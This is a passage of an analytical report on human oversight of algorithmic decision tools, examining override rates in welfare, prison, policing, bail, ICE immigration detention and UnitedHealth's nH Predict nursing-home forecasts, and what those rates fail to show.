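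The officer still has the right to decide, but other people have chosen the facts, categories and options, and those choices largely determine the decision. Giving the officer firmer authority to say no would not help this claimant, but a box for the claimant's explanation or time to make a phone call might.

An override rate would count the officer's approval as agreement with the software. It would also count agreement if a different officer, who knew about the hospital stay, entered the reply as on time so that the software never flagged the claim. The rate would therefore not show that the software decided the first case and an official decided the second.

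## How often do reviewers override algorithms, and what does the rate show?

Documented override rates run from under 1% of recommendations to more than half. The four tools below all rate people by need or risk, but what counts as an override differs among them.

| Tool | Period | What counts as an override | Rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: software sorting unemployed people into three groups for job-center help | Soon after its 2014 launch | A clerk refuses the group the software chose | Just under 1% | Scrapped in 2019 |
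| RisCanvi, Catalonia: ratings of prisoners' risk of reoffending, violence or escape | About 2021 | A professional changes the rating | 1%, or up to 5% | In use in 2026 |
| VioGén, Spain: police ratings of the danger to women who report domestic violence | 2014 or earlier | An officer changes the rating, which may only go up | About 5% | In use in 2026, overhauled in 2025 |
| Bail recommendations in a large US city | October 2016 to March 2020 | A defendant stays in jail against a recommendation to release (even if only for unpaid bail), or the reverse | 12% of release and 54% of detention recommendations, 18% overall | City suspended it in March 2020 |

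The US figures have the firmest basis. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) calculated them from the records of 37,855 cases before 62 judges. The Polish figure comes from what AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* calls early statistics. For RisCanvi, one official, Jordi Camps of the Catalan justice department, has given two figures. He told the newspaper El País that professionals change only 1% of ratings (Pascual, *RisCanvi*, 2021). In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, he says that staff and software agree in 95% of cases, "if not more". Both statements could be true, but a 5% rate of disagreement would be five times the 1% rate of changes.

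The VioGén figure comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, according to Eticas (2024), an organization that audits algorithms. The New York Times also found that police accepted about 95% of ratings, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Officers can raise a rating but not lower it, as Martínez Cristóbal explains in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (2026). An officer who thinks a rating is too high therefore cannot override it, and the case is counted as agreement.

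In the American courts, too, the override rate depends on what the algorithm recommends. The overall rate was 18%, but judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. In a study of sentencing by Stevenson and Doleac, judges overrode 57% of recommendations to divert offenders from prison and 27% of recommendations against diversion. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compares these rates with those of US immigration officers, who almost never overrode a recommendation to detain.

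### Why staff accept so much

In Poland, a clerk interviewed each unemployed person and matched the answers to preset options on a computer. The software then used 24 pieces of data to put the person in one of three groups. The third group, about 30% of people, included those with chronic illness, disability or addiction, and job centers had little to offer them. A clerk could override the software's choice, but most lacked the time to think a case through and feared trouble with supervisors if someone questioned the decision later. The rules also made it hard to change a person's group, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin.

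The low override rate reflected almost none of the job centers' discontent with the profiling. In an official evaluation, 44% of the centers called it useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. The system ended because of a court challenge, not overrides. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in law what data the tool could use, rather than leaving this to a government decision. The government then abolished the system.

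Spanish police who change a VioGén rating must write an additional report explaining why, and the specialized units are already overloaded. Martínez Cristóbal sees the low override rate as submission to the machine. The workload and paperwork make that plausible, though the rate could also reflect trust in the tool, as the European Data Protection Supervisor accepted. In Madrid in 2022, police accepted a low-risk rating for Lobna Hemid and sent her home without further protection. Her husband killed her seven weeks later (The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her*, 2024). Whether the officers should have raised her rating depends on what they knew that night, which the override rate does not measure.

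RisCanvi's low override rate may be consistent with careful review. Prison staff supply much of the tool's information, including judgments about a prisoner's impulsiveness and emotional stability. Carlos Castillo, a researcher who has studied the tool, told Pascual that people given the same 43 items predict about as well as the software. If the software mostly adds up judgments that staff have already made, they would often agree with its results.

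The override rate also covers only people who received a rating. According to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025), 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalonia between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time. Some had never been assessed, and others had assessments that had expired after six months, so reviewers had no current rating to override.

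### Two reviewers with the same rate

Even a complete and recent override rate says little without the machine's error rate. Imagine two machines that each make 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong ones the reviewer rejects | 20 | 20 |
| Correct ones the reviewer rejects | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Share of the machine's errors caught | 10% | 100% |
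| Wrong decisions after review | 190 | 10 |

Checking only the overrides would not show a difference between the two reviewers. Each made 30 overrides, 20 of them correct, and so reduced the number of wrong decisions by a net ten. They differ in the recommendations they accepted, among which A's reviewer missed 180 errors and B's missed none. An agency can discover this only by rechecking a sample of accepted cases. Likewise, a company that counts how often its programmers approve an AI agent's commands can find missed errors only by rechecking a sample of the approved commands.

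Rechecking requires a definition of "wrong", which normally comes from the system's own objective. Suppose machine B is the benefits office's software, and a recommendation to investigate is correct if the office recovers money. Of the 980 correct recommendations, 300 concern people who owed nothing but failed to answer a letter, which the office treats as an admission. The office takes money from them, so it counts those recommendations as correct. B's reviewer has caught every error by this standard, but the 300 people have still lost money they didn't owe. A reviewer who also rejected those cases would have an override rate of 33% and, by the office's standard, 310 mistakes instead of ten.

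Real outcomes do not provide a simple standard either. In 2014 data on RisCanvi, more than four in five predictions that a prisoner would reoffend were wrong. But a high rating may still have been reasonable on the evidence at the time, just as an investigation that finds nothing may have been. Staff could improve on the ratings only if they could tell in advance which predictions were wrong.

The *Informe Tiresias* (2024), data company Dribia's audit of RisCanvi for the Catalan government, found that the tool still predicted self-harm, violence in prison and violent reoffending with weights that experts had chosen in 2010. The cutoffs for a high rating kept false alarms low and therefore missed many dangerous prisoners. Among released prisoners who later committed another violent crime, the full version of the tool had rated 72% as low or medium risk. Dribia advised experts to review the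 cutoffs against the tool's purpose, since no cutoff could do well on every measure. Choosing a cutoff means deciding how many misses to accept for each false alarm, and staff who correct a few ratings in each hundred do not make that decision.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. Gupta describes two kinds of mistake it can produce in *Research summary* (2020). In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a police officer might fail to notice danger because VioGén shows a low score. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice despite evidence against it. For example, a benefits officer might approve an investigation even though the file contains proof of the claimant's innocence.

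Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested how people correct advice, and summarized the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict other people's scores on a math test from short profiles. The students could get advice from a statistical model or from other people. Sele and Chugunova matched the two sources so that their advice was almost identical, and told the students that both were equally accurate on average.

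The students adjusted the model's advice less often than the same advice from people, as automation bias would predict. Their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust advice with large errors than advice with small ones, whether it came from the model or from people. This is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on reviewers to catch serious errors. When the students did adjust the worst advice, they tended to change it by less. They had no training in the task and only short profiles to go on, so experienced officials with full files might do better. But the experiment shows that letting people correct a model doesn't ensure that they correct the advice that most needs it.

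People can also rely too little on an algorithm. After seeing it make a mistake, they may ignore its advice even if it still predicts better than a person. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. A reviewer prone to both too much and too little reliance might have a moderate override rate but judge poorly which cases to override.

Selective adherence means following a machine's advice when it fits what the reviewer already believes, often about a social group, and departing from it otherwise. A bail reform in Kentucky produced such a pattern. The reform set a default recommendation based on risk scores, and judges overrode it in favor of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. The judges' discretion widened the racial gap in detention before trial, as Lee, Alvero and colleagues recount in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026).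 A statewide override rate would hide this disparity because it would combine defendants who benefited from the default with those for whom judges set it aside.

Seeing a score may also change what a reviewer is trying to achieve. Lee and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Green and Chen in which risk assessments altered how people weighed risk against other considerations. People may then predict more accurately but make decisions that serve a policy's goals less well. The algorithm's objective has then influenced the reviewer's, which is the reverse of what human review is supposed to do.

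Green concludes from the wider research that people cannot reliably perform the oversight functions that policies assign them. Results vary more in the field studies, where the reviewer's information and skill make a large difference.

### When reviewers caught a fault

The best-known success comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a screening tool gives call workers a risk score for each report of child abuse or neglect, and the workers decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a fault made the tool miscalculate information about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, so some scores the workers saw were wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault to find out whether the workers noticed the errors.

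The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the tool could require a supervisor's approval. Their decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the scores they were shown. They also sent some low-scoring reports for investigation because of what they knew from experience or other records. By these measures, they avoided the errors of omission expected from automation bias.

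According to Gupta's summary, the workers had two advantages. They could look up the correct family history in the county's data systems, and they had screened reports for years before the tool arrived. The ETH students had neither advantage. Workers who learn the job with the tool already in place, or reviewers who see only a score, might not do as well.

Other research on the same county, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that the workers' judgment also narrowed a racial gap. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of reports selected for investigation. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9%. Discretion had the opposite effect in Kentucky, so it is hard to assume that human review generally corrects or adds bias.

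### When overrides made decisions worse

Judging bail overrides is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by using the court's near-random assignment of judges. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the fair comparison is an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The judge will have jailed some of those people, so their behavior is missing from the records. But other judges, who saw similar defendants, released nearly everyone with scores that low. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how the whole low-scoring group would have behaved.

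The comparison holds the release rate fixed, so it measures only whether the judge chose the right people to release. Being more lenient than the algorithm's designers does not count against the judge.

Overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at their own release rate, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had made their overrides at random. These shares depend heavily on the estimates for jailed defendants. Without the near-random assignment, the records would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

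The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court that ranked the judges by override rate would have learned almost nothing about which ones to trust.

The more accurate judges differed from the less accurate ones in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the more accurate judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less accurate ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The more accurate judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

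Accuracy here means success at the legal objective, which in that city is to release most defendants while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. This measure is reasonable for bail because the law forbids bail judges to pursue other aims. It would fit sentencing less well, because sentencing judges may weigh several aims. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. A measure based only on reoffending could count that leniency as error, although a judge may believe that young people deserve less punishment. Such overrides could be mistakes about risk or disagreements with the objective, and the override rate includes both.

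Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to the cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual practice soon afterward. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often did not make the decisions noticeably better.

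### When the score made little difference

A reviewer may usually agree with an algorithm only because the same facts lead both to the same conclusion. To measure the algorithm's influence, researchers have to change its advice while keeping the case the same. Lee and colleagues did this with 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle.

They built two models to predict admission using the same method, but trained one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate overall, but their scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, differed for 73.2% of applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. This avoided the ethical problem of deliberately giving anyone a score from a worse model.

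The experiment suggests that the scores were not driving admissions decisions. Where the models disagreed, about 4.4% of applicants got in when officers saw the higher score and about 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.21), and larger gaps between the two scores did not consistently produce larger effects. Someone looking only at the admissions records might have concluded that the scores were driving decisions, because applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in.

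This is good evidence that the choice of model did not have a large effect, though it does not rule out a modest one. The margin of error includes an increase of about one percentage point, a quarter of the 4% admission rate. The setting also favored independent judgment, because the officers had essays and recommendation letters to read and the university used the scores to help them direct their attention, with no automatic cutoff. Imai and colleagues' randomized trial of a bail risk score similarly found that giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions.

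Both admissions models had the same objective, to predict from the university's past decisions whom it would admit. The officers' choices were therefore independent of the differences between two versions of one objective. If past decisions had undervalued some kind of applicant, both models could have learned to do the same, and swapping one score for the other would not have revealed it.

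## What happened when US immigration officials changed a detention algorithm but kept its reviewers?

In June 2017, managers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, removed one of the answers their detention software could give but kept the officers and supervisors who reviewed its answers. Managers had edited the same software three years earlier because its reviewers disagreed with it so often. The 2017 change was larger than the one in the admissions experiment, where researchers swapped one score for another that predicted the same thing.

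### How the tool worked

ICE decides whether to detain the people it arrests while their deportation cases proceed. The law requires detention for some, such as people with certain criminal convictions. ICE may detain the others, release them on bond (a deposit of at least $1,500) or release them without bond. Because this detention is civil, not a criminal sentence, its accepted purposes are to protect the public and to prevent people from absconding.

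By the end of January 2013, ICE was using the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide. Officials had promised that it would make detention more uniform and tie it to risk. The scoring rules stayed secret until Evans and Koulish published them in *Manipulating Risk* (2020), after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

An officer first enters the person's criminal and immigration history, much of which the software draws from databases, and then asks about illness, pregnancy, family and other circumstances. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, reported in *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015) that officers had to ask as many as 178 questions, which added 15 to 30 minutes to each interview.

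The software checks whether the law requires detention and rates the person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. In the original version, the combination of ratings led to one of four outputs:

- release
- detain, but allow bond
- detain without bond
- leave the decision to a supervisor

The officer then agrees or disagrees, and must give reasons for disagreeing. A supervisor reviews the case and makes the final decision.

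The tool adds up point values that people chose, so it is not strictly an optimizer. Its objective is implicit in those values and in the rules that turn them into a recommendation. Evans and Koulish asked for the data that justified the values and received none. The DHS inspector general's office found that headquarters did not evaluate how often people absconded after the tool recommended their release. ICE therefore had no outcome records it could use to compare how well the tool and its reviewers judged risk.

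### How reviewers changed the tool

ICE's records for July 2012 to December 2013, which DHS OIG published, cover 228,095 decisions.

| Tool's recommendation | Cases | Reviewers followed it | Reviewers were harsher | Reviewers were more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 119,674 | 98% | Not possible | 2% |
| Detain, but allow bond | 64,892 | 28% | 66% | 6% |
| Release | 1,558 | 67% | 33% | Not possible |
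| None (left to a supervisor) | 41,971 | – | – | – |

ICE's official override rate for this period was 21.9%, but the total used to calculate it includes cases in which the tool made no recommendation. Without them, the rate is about 27%. In about 86% of all overrides, the tool would have allowed bond and the reviewers refused it. Officers had no legal choice about many of the people in the first row, which helps explain why they almost never departed from those recommendations.

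*The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) studied a larger set of 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. Officers objected more often when the tool rated someone a low danger. Under the main version in use after the 2012 election, they objected in 32.6% of low-danger cases and 17.8% of high-danger ones. Under the version in use before the 2016 election, the rates were 20.3% and 1.7%.

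The low ratings may often have been wrong, since officers met people in person and could notice things the points didn't cover. Koulish and Calvo instead attribute the objections to a preference for detention. Their best evidence is that officers' objections changed while the software stayed the same. The overall objection rate rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. On September 26, 2016, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Over the next two days, officers objected in 43.5% and then 53.1% of low-danger cases, compared with an average of 26% over about six weeks around the announcement.

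Two days of data are limited evidence, and the mix of cases was also changing. Koulish and Calvo used a statistical model to separate the effect of caseloads and other measured factors from the effect of officers' attitudes. In the model, attitudes accounted for slightly more than half of the gap between low-danger and high-danger cases under the 2016 version. That share could also include the effect of relevant facts about the cases missing from the data.

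Managers responded by changing the tool. In January 2014, headquarters told field offices that it was bringing the scoring closer to ICE's priorities and to the decisions officers were already making. It intended the change to produce a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". The new scoring gave more weight to criminal records, so fewer people received a low danger rating. From January to August 2014, the override rate was 7.6%.

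ICE credited the fall from 21.9% to 7.6% to this edit and an earlier set of changes in August 2013. The share of cases left to supervisors without a recommendation also fell, from 18.4% to 15.7%, so leaving more cases to them doesn't explain the drop. The edits probably don't explain all of it either, because Koulish and Calvo found that officers' objections had already nearly halved, from 30% to a little over 15%, during a year in which the tool's version stayed the same. Officers may have been getting used to the tool.

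The 2014 edit resembles training the hypothetical benefits office's software to predict its officer's approvals. Agreement between the tool and its reviewers had become a goal in itself. ICE told DHS OIG that the tool's main goals were consistency, transparency and closer alignment with ICE policies, and that some overrides were desirable. OIG was only partly satisfied. It concluded from ICE's description that ICE was measuring whether officers completed the assessment and whether recommendations "match the decisions officers would already make". It suggested measuring whether the tool gave officers better information.

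The new scoring applied across the country, so it also affected people whose local officers had been content with the old recommendations.

Some changes came from managers rather than reviewers. In February 2015, managers rewrote the scoring again to match new enforcement priorities announced by President Obama. They dropped nearly all the measures of community ties from the flight-risk score and replaced them with factors such as how recently a person had entered the country. They also removed the option to recommend bond. One change was lenient, since driving without a license and most other traffic offenses no longer counted toward a person's danger score. Evans and Koulish argue that by then the tool no longer measured risk and instead recommended detention for people the administration wanted to deport first.

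### How managers removed release

On June 5, 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. The tool could now only recommend detention without bond or leave the decision to a supervisor, which it did two-thirds less often than before. It began recommending detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Reviewers kept their formal power to disagree. According to the legal news site Above the Law (2018), an ICE spokesman confirmed the change to Reuters and pointed out that staff could override the tool.

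Hausman measured the effect of the software change using regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a sudden jump in results on the date of a change. Many other things affected immigration detention in 2017, including a new president's policies and changes in who was crossing the border. If those influences were gradual, people who appeared before officers shortly before or after June 5 would otherwise have had about the same chance of release. A sudden drop on that date is therefore evidence that the software change reduced releases. But the method cannot distinguish the software's effect from that of anything else that changed the same day.

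Releases, with or without bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool now recommended detention for many more people. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release, which undid some of the officers' limited resistance to the tool.

Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release. Releases still fell after the tool stopped making those recommendations, which suggests that officers would release some people only if the tool recommended it.

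There are at least two explanations for this. Officers may have relied on the tool to assess risk and not noticed, or not cared, that it no longer really did. Or they may have understood the edit as an order from management. Hausman suggests that officers may have so rarely overridden recommendations to detain because, unlike judges who set bail, they answer to supervisors. If the second explanation is right, managers might have achieved the same effect by telling officers in a memo to release fewer people. Outsiders could have seen and challenged a memo more easily, which is why Hausman argues that agencies should make such software changes openly.

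Officers may also have influenced the edit itself. In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) studied 33,413 cases from the New York City area and found that release decisions began to change in February 2017, when officers started departing from the tool's recommendations. They conclude that the June edit made an existing shift official. The two studies are compatible, since officers in New York may have changed their decisions first and the edit may then have produced a further, sudden drop across the country.

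Hausman also could not separate the effect of the changed recommendations from that of the changed flight-risk scores, because ICE changed both at the same time. The data contain no demographic information, so Hausman could not test whether the change affected some nationalities or racial groups more than others. The results show that the same reviewers, with the same formal powers, released about half as many people, but not whether the additional detentions prevented any crimes or missed hearings.

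An override rate would have been misleading about the change. When an officer detained a low-risk person in May 2017 against a recommendation to release, the decision was recorded as a disagreement. When the same officer detained a similar person in July on the tool's advice, the same decision was recorded as an agreement.

Plaintiffs in a 2020 New York lawsuit argued that the process denied people the "individualized determinations" that federal immigration law requires, according to The Intercept (2020). The NYCLU (2020), a civil liberties group, filed a court declaration in the case that used ICE's data to work out when the bond and release options had disappeared.

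### Who has to give reasons

In 2024 the inspector general examined the tool again, covering fiscal years 2022 and 2023. According to a summary in HSToday, a trade publication on homeland security, the tool had recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or about 3%. The inspectors checked a sample of 266 of these releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190 of them, or 71%.

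Reviewers therefore softened about as small a share of detention recommendations as in the tool's first 18 months, when they softened 2%. Between the two periods, managers had changed the scoring several times and removed two of the tool's four original outputs. The comparison is rough because both groups include people whom the law required ICE to detain. Still, the figures don't suggest that reviewers departed from the tool much more often to make up for the options it had lost.

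Officers have to explain a decision only if it departs from the tool's recommendation, so which decisions need explaining depends on what the tool recommends. Until June 2017, an officer who wanted to detain someone the tool had recommended releasing had to write down why. Managers then edited the tool but left the rule about explanations unchanged. After the edit, detention could no longer depart from the recommendation, so officers had to explain only releases.

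Writing an explanation takes time and gives a supervisor something to criticize, so the rule will make some releases seem not worth the effort, as with rejections in the model of vetoes. The rule also determines what an auditor can check. The inspectors could judge the reasons for releases because officers had to provide them. Officers owed no comparable explanation for the other 327,724 people, who stayed in detention, so this kind of audit can't find detentions that lack good reasons.

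There are good arguments for the rule. Explaining every decision would take time that officers could spend on the difficult ones. A mistaken release may also endanger other people, and 328 of those released were rated a high danger to the public. Detainees have traditionally been able to ask an immigration judge to reconsider, but nobody can appeal on behalf of someone a released detainee might harm.

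That last argument is weaker than it looks. The hearings are not automatic, many detainees have no lawyer to help them request one, and the judge does not see the tool's assessment. Evans and Koulish report that judges have denied bond in about 54% of these hearings since 2001. People who request a hearing may have stronger cases than those who don't, but the fact that judges did not deny bond in nearly half of the hearings suggests that some detentions would have been hard to justify if anyone had asked for reasons.

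The releases may also look riskier than they were. Of the 11,754 people released, 11,608 had a high flight-risk rating, but under the 2015 scoring, having arrived recently could be enough for that rating. A high rating is also a prediction, so it does not show that the person absconded. An officer may have had a good reason to release someone but failed to record it properly.

In many other cases, reviewers had no recommendation to review because officers had not used the tool. Officers skipped the assessment for 43% of detained people in fiscal year 2022 and 33% in 2023. Newark and New York completed all of their assessments, while Denver completed about a quarter. Officers in offices with low completion rates, such as Houston, told the inspectors that each office could "do things their way". ICE had put an office in charge of the process, but that office disbanded in January 2017 and ICE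 did not reassign the job.

Officers' disagreement with the tool had a different result in 2024 than it had ten years earlier. In the earlier period, officers wanted more detention than the tool recommended, and managers changed the scoring. In 2024, some officers wanted less, and the inspector general asked for a formal policy on how to justify departures, which ICE agreed to write. Scale may partly explain the difference, since reviewers rejected about 27% of recommendations in the first period and only 3% of detention recommendations in the second. The people responding also had different jobs. But in both cases, someone above the reviewers decided whether their overrides were a reason to correct the tool or to question the reviewers.

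*Punishing with Impunity*, a later article on the same tool, concludes that officers' use of detention defeated attempts at reform from above. That is a fair description of 2014, when managers gave way, though they could have kept the scoring and required stronger reasons for refusing bond. It fits 2017 less well, because by then managers and many officers wanted the same thing. There is little evidence in this history of what officers would have done if managers had tried to make the tool more lenient and kept trying.

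### A policy that leaves less to assess

ICE told the inspector general that it would finish new guidance for the tool by November 29, 2024, so it was still planning to use the tool then. It is unclear how much officers relied on the tool in 2025 and 2026. A new detention policy also left fewer decisions for which the tool could be used.

ICE issued the policy on July 8, 2025 (Immigration Policy Tracking Project). According to a February 2026 letter from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Jayapal, 2026), it requires ICE to detain people who have ever crossed the border away from an official entry point and to hold them until their cases end. If ICE applies the policy as written, neither a low risk rating nor an officer's disagreement can lead to release for anyone in this group. The policy also eliminates their bond hearings, where a judge could have reconsidered the officer's decision.

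According to the letter, more than 300 judges had rejected the policy. By September, hundreds of federal judges had ruled against it and the Supreme Court was likely to have the final say, according to Villagran (2026) in *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*. Unlike ICE's officers and supervisors, these judges do not work for the agency, and they can rule on the policy itself as well as on individual cases.

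## What happens when managers hold reviewers to the algorithm's answer?

In 2014, managers at ICE edited their software so that its output would match reviewers' decisions more often. Managers can also press reviewers to agree with the software. According to internal documents and former employees, UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, did this to staff who reviewed forecasts of how long patients would stay in nursing homes.

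The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans. The government pays these insurers a set amount per member, so they keep more money when members use less care. They must still cover what traditional Medicare covers, including medically necessary rehabilitation in a nursing home, such as after a stroke or a broken hip.

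The forecasts come from nH Predict, a program from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth's Optum division bought in May 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated it in a 2023 series for the health news outlet STAT, collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. A case manager enters details such as the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities. The program finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and predicts a length of stay and discharge date.

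The length of similar patients' stays is only a proxy for how long this patient needs to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that some people leave a nursing home because they can't pay or have poor insurance. Others leave early because they have family to help them. The forecast is also an average, so patients who are sicker than average will tend to need longer stays.

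### From forecast to target

For each case, a case manager collects the medical records, runs the program, and either asks for more days or recommends ending payment. A naviHealth physician, who holds the formal authority, then makes the final decision.

Former employees said the forecast had served as a guide until Optum took over. In 2022, managers set case managers a goal of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the forecast days, and in 2023 they narrowed it to less than 1%. The goal applied to all of a case manager's patients as a group, so if ten patients had forecasts totaling 100 days, their stays had to total under 101 days to meet the 2023 goal.

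One case manager had 27 patients, including a man in his 80s with a forecast of 17 days. If all 27 had the same forecast, their stays would total 459 days. A 1% margin would allow fewer than five extra days across the whole group, while the 3% goal would have allowed almost 14. One patient who needed an extra week would exceed the 1% margin unless another patient left early.

This goal would be hard to meet even if the forecast were unbiased. Suppose that actual stays average 17 days, with a standard deviation of eight days. A case manager who had no influence on anyone's discharge would then miss the 1% goal by chance with about 46% of such caseloads. Chance would matter much less across a whole company, because the long and short stays would nearly cancel out. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the target used company-wide data and that missing it led only to a closer look at the reasons.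 But managers had also written the target into an individual case manager's performance goals.

The 2023 goal counted "short stays", in which patients soon returned to the hospital or chose to recover at home. By the same arithmetic, a patient with a 17-day forecast who got worse and returned to the hospital after three days would free 14 days for the case manager's other patients.

Case managers who disagreed with a forecast could still ask for more days, but former employees said that supervisors questioned people who did so repeatedly and asked whether they needed retraining. Managers also supplied arguments to use against nursing homes that thought a patient wasn't ready to leave, such as "Why would this patient be any different?" In the model of vetoes, a reviewer rejects a proposal only if the improvement is worth the effort. Here the reviewer's job was also at stake, and the benefit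 went to the patient rather than the reviewer.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including her length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so that target may not have been the only cause. Lynch and two other former case managers said the company denied most of their requests for extensions.

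The physicians could overrule a case manager who took the risk, just as ICE supervisors could overrule officers who ordered a release. In 2021, employees complained that physicians had ended payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, although it was clear from the case notes that the patients weren't ready to leave. A supervisor admitted that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth told Ross and Herman that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read the whole file.

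The target also makes the forecast harder to check. If staff arrange for patients to leave on the predicted date, the prediction will look accurate in the records, whether or not the patients were ready. NaviHealth had published no studies of how well nH Predict performed in practice.

There was a reasonable case for using nH Predict. Nursing homes had long profited by keeping some Medicare patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather recover at home, where the risk of infection is also lower. Several former employees found the program helpful and objected only to how managers used it.

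The target also can't explain every denial that matched a forecast. In 2019, before Optum bought naviHealth, the program predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, was a naviHealth client. It stopped paying on day 17, when she still couldn't dress herself. A naviHealth physician had cited the forecast when concluding that she no longer qualified for care. More than a year later, a judge found the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

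### Does the tool decide coverage?

UnitedHealth denies that it holds reviewers to the algorithm's answer. An Optum spokesperson told Becker's, a trade publication, that nH Predict is "used as a guide" for providers and families, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. The company also told Ross and Herman that physicians make every denial and that it doesn't judge employees on a single measure.

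The forecast determined when staff reviewed a patient's progress, and the people preparing the file had a target based on it. Even if the program has never issued a denial and a physician makes every final decision, that physician could still mostly see cases that other staff had prepared with the predicted date in mind.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority's staff on the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found a steep rise in UnitedHealth's denials of post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) but could not show that nH Predict caused it. The report draws on more than 280,000 pages from three insurers. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, refused 8.7% of requests for advance approval of post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while its refusal rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. For skilled nursing homes,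 refusals rose from 1.4% to 12.6%, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth handled those requests.

These figures concern admission to a facility, whereas the 1% target concerned the length of stay after admission. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict made no decisions about admission. Two naviHealth employees, one current and one former, told Ross and Herman that staff had used it to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023. The subcommittee's staff relied on STAT's reporting for the targets, so their report doesn't independently confirm them. The subcommittee's staff also observed that informal pressure on employees is unlikely to show up in computer code or official communications.

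The investigators did find software that increased denials while people still made the final decisions. In 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a different program, which approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to human reviewers. Reviews became faster and denials increased. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, denials rose because reviewers were finding evidence against approval that they had previously missed. If that was right, the software made the reviewers more accurate, at least by the insurer's standard.

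### Why a successful appeal may leave the forecast untouched

Patients whose payments stop can appeal to an outside contractor that settles coverage disputes for Medicare. Its review is more independent than the case manager's because the contractor doesn't work for the insurer and has no target for length of stay.

Most denials never reach an independent reviewer. In 2022, Medicare Advantage insurers denied about 3.4 million requests for advance approval across all kinds of care, according to figures from the research group KFF cited by the Senate subcommittee. Patients challenged fewer than 10% of those denials, and the insurers themselves reversed the vast majority of the ones challenged.

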